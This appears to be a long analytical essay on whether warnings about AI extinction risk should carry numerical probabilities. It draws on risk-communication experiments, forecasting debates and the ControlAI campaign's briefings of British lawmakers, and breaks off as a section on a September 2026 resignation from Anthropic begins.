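For decades, researchers who study climate, health and weather warnings have given people the same forecast in words or in numbers, then compared what they understood, how much they trusted the forecaster and sometimes what they decided to do. Nobody seems to have done this for AI warnings. In those other fields, a percentage usually makes a forecast clearer without much loss of trust in the forecaster. But it doesn't reliably make people more worried, and it may reassure them when the probability is low.

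Most of these experiments compare a number with a phrase such as "unlikely". The extinction statement has no phrase for likelihood, so the results apply to it only loosely. They apply better to the speeches and articles that described the risk in words.

### What people take "unlikely" to mean

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gives fixed meanings to phrases such as "very likely", which means a probability above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the phrases that way. They showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability the scientists had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also click a button to see the IPCC's definitions,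 and the rest saw a range of percentages beside each phrase.

| Phrase | IPCC's meaning | Median answer, no range in the sentence | Median answer, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence left out the numerical range, the median answer was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers thought "very likely" meant less than 70%. Printing the range in the sentence cut the share of answers outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%, but many people still misread it.

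Some of the sentences were awkward. In one, it was "very unlikely" that heat waves would "not continue to become more frequent", and a reader could easily lose track of the negatives. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase, so the grammar probably doesn't explain the result.

Budescu and other colleagues later repeated the test with almost 11,000 people in 17 languages. Budescu reported in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016) that people in every sample read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of people interpreted the phrases as the IPCC did from the words alone, and 40% did when they also saw the numbers.

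Not everyone at the IPCC saw a need to change. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft one of its summaries, told Verma, Howgego and Padma that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and raised no serious objection. That is weak evidence that they understood, because people who misread a phrase rarely know it. Budescu calls this an "illusion of communication", in which everyone assumes others use the words as they do.

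Experts misunderstand each other too, especially about rare and deadly events. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. The paper suggests that some forecasters consider even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche high. An AI researcher who calls a catastrophe "likely" might also have a low probability in mind, and a reader who took the word to mean "more likely than not" would then badly overestimate that researcher's p(doom).

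People would rather give a probability in words but receive it as a number. Erev and Cohen (1990) described this pattern, which psychologists now call the preference paradox, in *Verbal versus numerical probabilities*. One possible reason speakers prefer words is that a forecast in words is harder to prove wrong. Listeners' preference for numbers weakens when nobody knows the probability precisely, so people may want a percentage for extinction from AI less than they want one for rain.

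Probability words should cause the same confusion in AI warnings, since the problem comes more from the language than from the climate. But a percentage only clarifies what the speaker believes. The IPCC can base its figures on measurements and climate models, while a signer's 10% is a judgement about something that has never happened. Budescu and colleagues also recommended giving probabilities mainly for precisely defined events. Most p(doom) figures don't meet that condition, because people disagree about what counts as doom.

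### When a number makes people calmer

If people read verbal probabilities as closer to 50% than the speaker intended, using a number instead should make a high probability seem higher and a low one seem lower.

*When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, describes two experiments that fit this pattern. In one, Peters and colleagues told people about a medicine's side effects, which had probabilities of 14% or less. People who saw the numbers were more willing to take the medicine than people who didn't, apparently because descriptions without numbers made the side effects seem riskier. In the other, Doyle and colleagues described a possible volcanic eruption with higher probabilities, such as 73–83%. More people recommended an evacuation when they saw percentages than when they saw words.

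Many estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe are low, including the 5% median from AI Impacts' surveys. On this evidence, a campaigner who replaces "a serious risk" with "a 5% risk" could leave the audience better informed but calmer. A campaigner whose own estimate is 80% has more to gain from giving the figure. But people weigh a medicine's side effects against its benefits, and they may treat a 5% chance of extinction quite differently from a 5% chance of nausea.

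The choice of words also matters. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) compared "it is unlikely" with "there is a small possibility" in an experiment on 481 people in Britain. On average, people put "unlikely" at 24% and "a small possibility" at 19%. But when they had to complete a sentence about a possible flood, 97% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why it would not happen, compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility". The paper cites an earlier study in which players of a computer game were less likely to evacuate an area when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told it had "a small probability".

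By this reasoning, when Rishi Sunak spoke of losing control of AI in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", he drew attention to the chance that it wouldn't happen. He could have drawn attention to the danger by describing the same odds as "a small chance".

In another experiment, one of the closest parallels to the missing test for AI, Juanchich and colleagues gave 802 people one of four versions of an IPCC projection about whether warming would reach 3°C. One version called this "unlikely", one gave it "a small probability", one gave it a 10–33% probability, and one said that warming was likely not to reach 3°C. People who read the numerical version or "a small probability" focused on the possibility that warming would reach 3°C. They also thought more scientists would agree with the projection than readers of "unlikely" did. But all four groups were about equally concerned.

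The experiment had about 200 people per version, so it could have missed a small effect on concern. Most participants had also probably been hearing about climate change for years. In a later experiment about rising temperatures, people who read the more positive wording did report greater concern than those who read the negative wording. Neither result gives much support to the idea that a percentage frightens people more than a well-chosen phrase does.

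### Trust in the number and trust in the speaker

Isaac King thought that probabilities would make warnings about AI easier to dismiss. If so, people should trust a speaker less for using them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested the related fear that admitting uncertainty about a figure damages trust.

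In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only one figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

Van der Bles and colleagues then combined the results of this and three similar experiments, which had 4,249 participants in all. They reported the effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

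| How the text expressed uncertainty | Effect on trust in the figure | Effect on trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |

Seeing a range around a figure somewhat reduced people's trust in the figure, but hardly reduced their trust in the people who produced it. Reading only that the figure was uncertain reduced their trust in both by more. In a field test, readers of the BBC News website saw the unemployment rate given as 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%" or an estimate "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The 1,531 readers who answered questions afterwards found the version with the range more uncertain but trusted it as much as the others.

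Later research is mostly consistent with this. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, people again trusted information less after an unquantified admission of uncertainty than after a range. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Twenty-three of the studies had found no effect individually. Most of the studies used fictitious speakers, so they can't show what happens when the audience already has an opinion about the person giving the estimate, as many people do about Elon Musk or Sam Altman.

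These results are limited evidence about AI warnings. The uncertainty in the experiments was about how accurately officials had counted unemployed people, who can be counted, at least in principle. A probability of extinction is not that kind of measurement. Van der Bles and her colleagues also gave everyone a figure or a range and varied what they said about the uncertainty, so they did not test the effect of adding a probability to a warning that had none. An equivalent experiment on AI warnings would compare a warning of "10%" with one of "10%, but it could be anywhere from 2% to 30%".

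The experiments suggest that someone who publishes an estimate loses little by saying how rough it is. In one experiment, van der Bles and her colleagues reported a fall in unemployment of 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. The top of that range is almost 13 times the bottom, but people trusted the figure about as much as they did without the range. Trust in the number fell when the researchers gave only the range. Joseph Carlsmith's range for AI catastrophe was wider still, from about 1% to 40%, and nobody seems to have tested how the public reacts to a range like that.

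### After the forecast

A forecaster's credibility also depends on the outcome. Jenkins and colleagues asked 291 people to imagine an erupting volcano. An expert told them that lava was "unlikely" to travel 3.5 kilometres, that there was a "20% likelihood" of it, or both, in either order. Participants rated how knowledgeable the expert was and how much they trusted the expert, then learned that the lava had travelled that far.

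The expert lost credibility in every version, most with "unlikely" and least with "20% likelihood". Credibility fell even with the number alone, although an event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. Putting the number in brackets after "unlikely" protected the expert's credibility much less than using the number alone. In a second experiment, about a flood or a forest fire, an expert who gave a range of 10–30% did no worse than one who said 20%. The researchers think that "unlikely" makes people focus on the event not happening, so they feel misled when it does.

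In both experiments, the format had no clear effect on decisions such as whether to evacuate or how much to pay for home insurance. People did think better of the expert who had used a number.

*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) also found that when an event forecast as unlikely happened, forecasters who had used numbers were judged more credible than those who had used words. The effect reversed when the event did not happen.

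For AI extinction, only that second result can matter much. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to compare the credibility of people who said "10%" and people who said "unlikely". As long as humanity survives, anyone who gave a low probability will look right, and in that case words seem to serve the speaker better. Someone who gave an 80% chance of extinction by a certain date could lose much credibility when the date passed.

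Even then, one outcome can't show whether 10% was a good estimate, because the event usually doesn't happen whether its chance is 1% or 10%. People can judge weather forecasters by checking, over hundreds of days, whether it rained on about a tenth of the days with a 10% forecast, but nobody can do this for human extinction. The expert in the volcano experiment at least based the 20% on the volcano's recent history.

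Someone with a public p(doom) faces a more immediate danger from changing their mind, as Dan Hendrycks did. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues had 800 people read a statement from an invented health authority saying it had found no link between a new COVID-19 vaccine and heart inflammation. When the finding later changed, the authority kept more trust if it had been open about the uncertainty from the start. This may be the most useful result for people who estimate AI risk, because their estimates are bound to change as the technology does.

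### Strong feelings and small probabilities

When an outcome is frightening enough, people may not pay attention to its probability, even if they understand it. All the experiments so far assume that they do. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee argued that people are less sensitive to differences in probability when an outcome arouses strong feelings.

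In one experiment, researchers asked some students how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, and others how much they would pay to avoid a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock.

| Outcome | Median price to avoid a 1% chance | Median price to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the probability became 99 times as high, students would pay 18 times as much to avoid the loss, but less than one and a half times as much to avoid the shock. They seem to have paid mainly to stop thinking about a shock, however likely it was. Rottenstreich and Hsee found something similar with pleasant outcomes. Given a choice between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star, 70% of students took the money. When the choice was between a 1% chance of each, 65% chose the kiss.

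In 2002, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein built on such results to make a broader argument about what he called "probability neglect". When a danger arouses strong emotion, he argued, people think about how bad the worst case would be and largely ignore how unlikely it is. They may then demand that governments act against tiny risks, and telling them the probability is low may do little to calm them. Sunstein considered this a problem for democratic government, though a campaigner might see it as a chance to win support.

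If people react to extinction as those students reacted to the shock, it would hardly matter whether the probability in a warning was 1%, 10% or 50%. A vivid account of the danger would be enough without a number, and a low number would do little to weaken the warning.

The evidence is too weak to support Sunstein's argument. Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, repeated the one offering a choice between the kiss and the money. According to FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online database of replications, the project found a very small effect in the opposite direction (*d* = −0.08). This is strong evidence against the kiss experiment's finding, but the project did not repeat the shock experiment, which is closer to a warning.

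Makani et al. (2024) report related effects in other laboratory studies. In one, Pachur and colleagues asked Swiss students how much they would pay to avoid side effects of a medicine, such as memory loss. They then used each student's prices to construct choices about side effects and equivalent choices about money. This was a fairer comparison than a shock against $20, because both outcomes were equally bad by the student's own valuation. According to Makani et al., this line of research shows that people make worse decisions when the outcomes arouse strong feelings. The research supports a milder claim than Sunstein's, that emotion makes people less sensitive to probability but does not make them ignore it.

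Extinction may also be too abstract to frighten many people, whereas a student can easily imagine an electric shock. In the 2026 poll by The Argument, most voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction didn't name it among their top two issues, and messages about existential risk came last in the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues. If extinction doesn't arouse strong feelings, probability neglect wouldn't apply, and a campaigner would first need to make the danger feel real.

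Stories may persuade people better than figures. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that stories increased people's perception of environmental risks and their willingness to act, while the effect of statistics depended more on the circumstances. But people who warn about pollution can tell true stories about its victims, whereas those who warn about human extinction from AI have to invent theirs, and the audience may dismiss them as science fiction.

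### Numbers about agreement

Campaigners often say that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing global warming. This figure measures agreement about the cause of warming, not the probability of harm. Scientists who agree on the cause could still disagree about how bad the damage will be. Similarly, a list of signatures shows who shares a view, but not how likely they think a disaster is.

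In a 2015 study, Sander van der Linden, who also worked on the trust experiments, and other colleagues tested the 97% message on about 1,100 Americans. People who saw it raised their estimates of the scientific consensus by about 13 percentage points. The researchers called this a "gateway" to other changes, arguing that people who see more agreement become more convinced that climate change is real, then more worried, and finally more supportive of action.

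Dan Kahan of Yale Law School disputed the later steps. When he reanalysed the data, he found no significant difference in support for action between people who had read the message and people who hadn't. He also pointed out that campaigners had publicised the consensus for years without ending the political divide over climate change in the United States.

A much larger experiment partly supports both sides. Bojana Većkalov and colleagues (2024) told people in 27 countries that experts agree about climate change, in a study of 10,527 participants. The message had a medium-sized effect on how much agreement people thought there was (*d* = 0.47), but very small effects on their beliefs about climate change (0.06 to 0.10) and their worry (0.05). It did not directly increase support for public action.

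The extinction statement might have had a larger effect than this, because its message was newer. Većkalov and colleagues found larger effects among people less familiar with the climate consensus, and in 2023 few people would have known that the heads of the leading AI companies feared extinction.

But the AI Impacts surveys showed that AI researchers have nothing like a 97% consensus on extinction, so an honest message about agreement would have to reveal a lot of disagreement. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, combined 43 articles and found a small negative effect when communicators said that experts disagreed (*d* = −0.12). When communicators admitted to gaps in knowledge instead, their credibility rose very slightly (*d* = 0.09).

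A list of signatures avoids this problem by leaving out everyone who didn't sign. Readers of the extinction statement saw more than 350 names but not how many people the Center had asked or how many had refused, which makes the list more persuasive but less informative than a survey.

Experiments on how people combine forecasts suggest another advantage for a list without numbers. *How to Combine Experts' Predictions?*, from the American Council on Science and Health, describes research in which people heard the same prediction from more than one expert. When each expert gave a probability of about 60%, people averaged the numbers and stayed near 60%. When each expert said "likely", people took each repetition as further evidence and became more confident than any of the experts.

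By the same logic, if 350 people each put the risk of extinction at 10%, a reader would end up at about 10%, but if they all called it a serious danger, the reader might end up more worried than the average signer. However, the participants in that research judged forecasts from only a few experts, and it isn't clear that the effect would hold for a list of hundreds.

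## Should warnings to governments carry probabilities?

In December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader of the US Senate, opened a forum on AI by asking all the participants for their p(doom). One participant called it "kind of surreal", according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). The answers varied widely, and some people declined to give one. Schumer said that some participants were less worried about catastrophe than he had expected.

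A government has more use for a probability than a voter does, and more need to know where the number came from. A voter can worry about AI without having to decide anything, but a government has to weigh this danger against others, and any restrictions it places on AI will burden particular companies and people.

### What a number can do for an official

Schumer's question at least showed him that his guests disagreed. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, whose writer puts the risk of extinction at about 80%, recommends asking it for that reason. If someone at a leading AI company answers less than 1%, the writer would explain the basic arguments for the danger. If the answer is 80%, the writer would discuss what a person in that job should do about it. Had they not been asked for a number, both employees might have said that they took the risk seriously. The writer uses the number only to start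 the conversation, which should then move to the reasons behind it.

An official can also compare a probability with the highest risk the government is willing to accept. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, recommends asking policymakers what that limit is. Suppose a minister will not tolerate more than a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. Two advisers who put the chance at 1% and 20% disagree greatly, but both estimates are over the limit. If an adviser only calls the risk "serious", the minister can't tell whether it is over the limit.

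The Metaculus employee cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine as an example of what verbal forecasts leave out. In December 2021 the site asked forecasters whether Russia would invade before 2023, and their combined estimate rose from 34% on 15 December to 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. The invasion began on 24 February. During those weeks, Foreign Policy wrote that Moscow probably wouldn't attack, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and an Al Jazeera headline ruled it out. Anyone following the forecast could see the estimated risk growing. But this is one favourable case, and the question had a deadline and a clear answer, which most p(doom) estimates lack.

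An example in the post also unintentionally supports using numbers. In it, someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. Those figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Nobody could have caught the mistake if the person had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "small".

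### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the estimates

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan, one of the pause letter's critics, and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor argued against governments using such figures, though they don't object to academics or companies making these forecasts. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government restricts the release of AI models that anyone can download because a forecaster puts the risk at 10%, it owes the people who lose by the decision an explanation of that figure, which the forecaster has to be able to supply.

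They then consider how a forecaster might justify the number. Most risk estimates rely on a reference class, a set of similar past cases. An insurer, for example, works out a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal adds that a trend line drawn from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but it would describe current systems, and the worry is about future ones.

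A forecaster can also work from theory. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but they can extrapolate from the thousands of small ones they have recorded. Scientists can use physics and data from nuclear tests to roughly estimate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. The risk from AI depends on how the technology will develop and how people will govern it, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

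That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 still ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Their written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

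A forecaster could still point to a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G. F always knows the true probability of an event and reports it. G knows it too but never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one question in a hundred. A common way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If *ε* is G's minimum forecast, G's average score is worse than F's by

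*ε*³ / 3 = 0.01³ / 3 ≈ 0.0000003

Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that an accurate forecaster would score better than one who exaggerates rare dangers. With a logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily, it would take about a hundred million. So a forecaster could greatly exaggerate every rare danger and still have an excellent record.

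Those totals assume that F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 80,000 questions would be enough for the Brier score under the same assumptions. That is still far more than most forecasters answer, so the argument holds, but less strongly.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high more often than too low. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring adds to the bias because it gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong, so someone unsure whether to say 0% or 2% does better to say 2%.

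Officials may not understand these probabilities. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom), or estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower. They think experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which politicians then interpret as vague fears.

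They worry most that a government might take the figures literally. Even a 0.01% chance of everyone dying means 800,000 expected deaths, which could seem to justify drastic measures. They want governments to choose policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger.

### Where the replies land

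Aryeh Englander gave the most effective reply to that last claim, in the discussion on AI Snake Oil, as Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter was then called. He asked whether uncertainty "cuts both ways", arguing that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. He accepted that policies should be worth having if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also be worth having if it is high.

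In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom, so they discuss only the reasons why estimates might be too high. The pause letter put that burden on developers. Someone who agrees with the letter about this can accept nearly everything Narayanan and Kapoor write about forecasting and still want restrictions, because nobody can show that a risk is low without being able to estimate it.

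The two largely agree that people can give probabilities to events that happen only once, but object that these particular probabilities lack a justification the public could examine. The podcast Doom Debates missed this argument when it accused them of misunderstanding Bayesian probability, in which a probability measures how strongly a person believes something and can apply to such events.

The Metaculus employee gave a better example, the use of nuclear weapons. Only one war has involved them, so forecasters have almost no past cases to work from there either, but officials still have to consider whether a step in Ukraine would make their use more likely. Trying to estimate the change can show officials which events to watch for, even if the final number is poor. The employee also pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts in words, such as the claim that restrictions would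 increase the risk, and asked how large the increase would be.

### Objections from people who fear AI

Isaac King and Eliezer Yudkowsky both take the danger seriously but dislike p(doom). King thinks a high p(doom) now shows which side a person is on. People worried about AI celebrate when someone powerful uses the term, and their opponents reply with "doomer". Narayanan and Kapoor suspected the same. An official who hears "80%" then can't tell how much of the figure reflects group loyalty rather than a forecast.

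Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. A single probability doesn't show what its author expects governments to do. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a chance *q* of an international treaty on AI, and puts the risk of catastrophe at *a* with the treaty and *b* without it. The adviser's overall estimate is then

p(doom) = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

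| Adviser | Chance of a treaty | Risk with it | Risk without it | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 25% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Ben | 25% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Cara | 90% | 5% | 50% | 9.5% |

Ana and Ben give the same figure, but only Ana thinks the treaty would help. Cara has the lowest p(doom) and expects the most from the treaty. If a minister took her 9.5% as a reason not to pursue it, the risk would rise to 50% by her estimate. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a similar point about asteroids. If humanity were certain to deflect any that came near, the chance of extinction from an asteroid would be close to zero, but that would be a terrible reason to stop deflecting them.

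Asking for the risk with and without a particular policy would mostly solve this problem. Yudkowsky's question still involves probabilities to some extent, because hardly any policy could rule out extinction, and someone would have to decide whether a treaty that left a 5% risk had "prevented" it.

These objections also apply to a statement without numbers, though not all equally. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagreed with the extinction statement but called it "admirably blunt" for not giving a number. By their own standard, a minister who restricted AI because several hundred experts called extinction risk a priority would have to explain the decision to the public just as fully as one who cited a 10% risk. Leaving out a number avoids false precision, but it also gives sceptics less to check. The statement is even less informative than p(doom) about which policies would help. King's complaint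 hardly applies to it, because the heads of the leading AI companies signed it alongside some of their critics, so a signature was a poor guide to which side someone was on.

### Security officials and percentages

Intelligence agencies have argued for decades about whether to put probabilities in their warnings. Many prefer phrases such as "likely", partly because they fear that a percentage would make a guess look scientific and encourage leaders to act on it. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested that fear on 407 national security officials, most of them senior American military officers, and on a larger group recruited online.

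The first experiment used three stories, about proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces. Each story had an optimistic, a middle and a pessimistic version. Some respondents read the analysts' estimates in words and the others in percentages. In the middle version of the hostage story, for example, the hostages were "likely" or 65% likely to be in the building. Respondents then rated on seven-point scales how strongly they supported the operation and how strongly they supported waiting for more information. Officials at the National War College and the online group read all three stories, each in one version. Officials at Air University read only the middle version of the hostage story.

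| Respondents | Change in support with percentages, middle hostage story | Change across all stories |
|---|---|---|
| 1,458 people online | −0.98 | −0.45 |
| 208 officials, National War College | −0.92 | −0.10 |
| 199 officials, Air University | −0.81 | Not tested |

Percentages clearly lowered support for acting online and at Air University, but the overall change at the War College was small enough to be chance. At Air University, support for waiting also rose from 3.1 to 4.1. In the middle hostage story, percentages lowered support for acting by a similar amount in all three groups, so the effect seems real for that story, but it was much weaker in the other stories.

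Part of the fall may have come from how the researchers converted words into numbers, which may have made the mission in the hostage story riskier for people who saw numbers. The numerical version gave an "unlikely" risk of harming civilians as 35%, but an earlier review that the researchers cite found that people usually take "unlikely" to mean about 16%. The numerical version also gave "likely" and "very likely" as 65% and 80%, while the review put them at about 69% and 85%. The hostages therefore had about a 52% chance of rescue in the numerical version (0.65 × 0.80), compared with about 59% for a typical reader of the words (0.69 × 0.85).

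If percentages do make officials more cautious, the effect on AI policy would depend on which option they considered risky. They might become less willing to allow the development of superintelligence if they considered that risky, or less willing to halt it if they thought a halt was risky because it would reduce growth and might let China move ahead. In the experiment, the risky option was always a proposed operation, and its counterpart in most AI debates would be the new regulation.

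Friedman and colleagues also had officials produce the estimates themselves, as Schumer asked his guests to do. The officials judged 35 statements about foreign affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or seven set phrases. The researchers converted the answers to a common scale and graded them with Brier scores. Officials who used percentages did 14% worse than those who used phrases. They chose more extreme answers, which receive a larger penalty when wrong. Giving a false statement a 90% chance of being true adds a penalty of 0.81, compared with 0.49 for a 70% chance.

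The weakest forecasters accounted for most of the difference. Among respondents who scored better than the median, percentages did not significantly affect accuracy. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence among national security officials.

For people with forecasting practice, numbers seem worth the effort, at least on ordinary questions. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) used 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to test the common claim that precise probabilities add only arbitrary detail. They concluded that adding numerical estimates to verbal ones would make foreign policy debate more informative. However, their study covered only questions whose answers they could check.

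### What British lawmakers heard

Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025 for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. Her account, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, gives no probability of extinction. She advises against opening with the claim that AI poses an extinction risk, because the listener will ask "How so?" and a stranger from a campaign group lacks the authority to answer. Instead, she began with the extinction statement and then handed over the list of signers. Some lawmakers were surprised to find the heads of AI companies on it, and one remarked that "there's even Bill Gates".

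She did use other numbers. She told lawmakers that 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release, and she suggests quoting Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who said people understood perhaps 3% of how AI systems work. She also handed out newspaper articles, which lawmakers often asked to keep.

One in three of the lawmakers García Martínez met agreed to support ControlAI's campaign publicly. The difficulties she describes have little to do with the lack of a probability. Some lawmakers suspected that company heads were exaggerating to attract investment, one trusted company boards to stop anything too dangerous, and a staff member thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. Lawmakers also needed something they could repeat to constituents, and she found that they soon forgot detailed arguments.

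By May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement, which begins with the words of the extinction statement and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. It contains no probability either. The signatory count comes from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, who say they belong to a group that works with ControlAI. They report that nearly half of the lawmakers who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting.

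This is good evidence that legislators will endorse a warning about extinction without being told the odds. It doesn't show that a figure would have put them off, because ControlAI doesn't seem to have tried the same briefing with a figure included. Signing also commits a backbencher to much less than voting for an expensive law does.

Some peers added a percentage to the warning. In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, recorded in Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026), Lord Fairfax quoted the extinction statement and said that AI should be "the" global priority, where the statement has "a". He then cited Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as putting the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. *AI Safety Briefing*, a leaflet addressed to the US Congress, pairs the statement with the same range but describes the event as "civilizational catastrophe". In 2025, Amodei himself gave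 a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". These sources attach similar percentages to different events, and a listener would have had no way of knowing that.

The survey of AI researchers was misreported in the same way. *A pause on superintelligent AI*, an article by lovkush about a Lords debate, says that "a majority" of researchers in 2022 gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The survey found that at most half did.

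Warnings in words are more likely than numerical ones to stay accurate when repeated, because they contain less that can go wrong. In the same debate as Lord Fairfax, Lord Goldsmith told the Lords that hundreds of experts had "recently" signed the extinction statement, according to Hansard. The statement was by then more than two and a half years old, but its wording had not gone out of date, as a signer's probability estimate might have.

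Neither kind of warning changed the government's position. On 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt, who thanked ControlAI for its support, asked ministers in the Lords about their plans for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI (Hansard). The technology minister Liz Lloyd replied that Britain would protect itself best by becoming a leader in developing and using AI, according to *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026).

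### Likelihood in draft laws

A law based on a warning has to specify when it applies, and two British proposals that ControlAI helped to write do this without a percentage. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and colleagues from other parties proposed one of them, an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. lgonza and a co-author write that the amendment defines an emergency as a situation with a "reasonable likelihood" of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life on a large scale.

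That definition combines severity with a probability expressed in words. It leaves the minister to decide whether a 5% chance of mass deaths is a "reasonable likelihood", and a court might later have to decide whether the minister was right. In an emergency, nobody could measure the risk well enough to know whether it had passed a fixed threshold such as 5%, even though a percentage would look clearer.

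Sobel also introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill targets a type of system, so applying it would mainly require determining what a system can do. Parliament would have to settle the argument about likelihood once, when it voted on the bill. It very rarely passes individual members' bills.

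IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a September 2026 report that senators of both parties were working on AI safety legislation largely because Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned and warned of human extinction.

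## Did a stated probability help the September 2026 warnings spread?

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. In the first post, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Later in the thread, he wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

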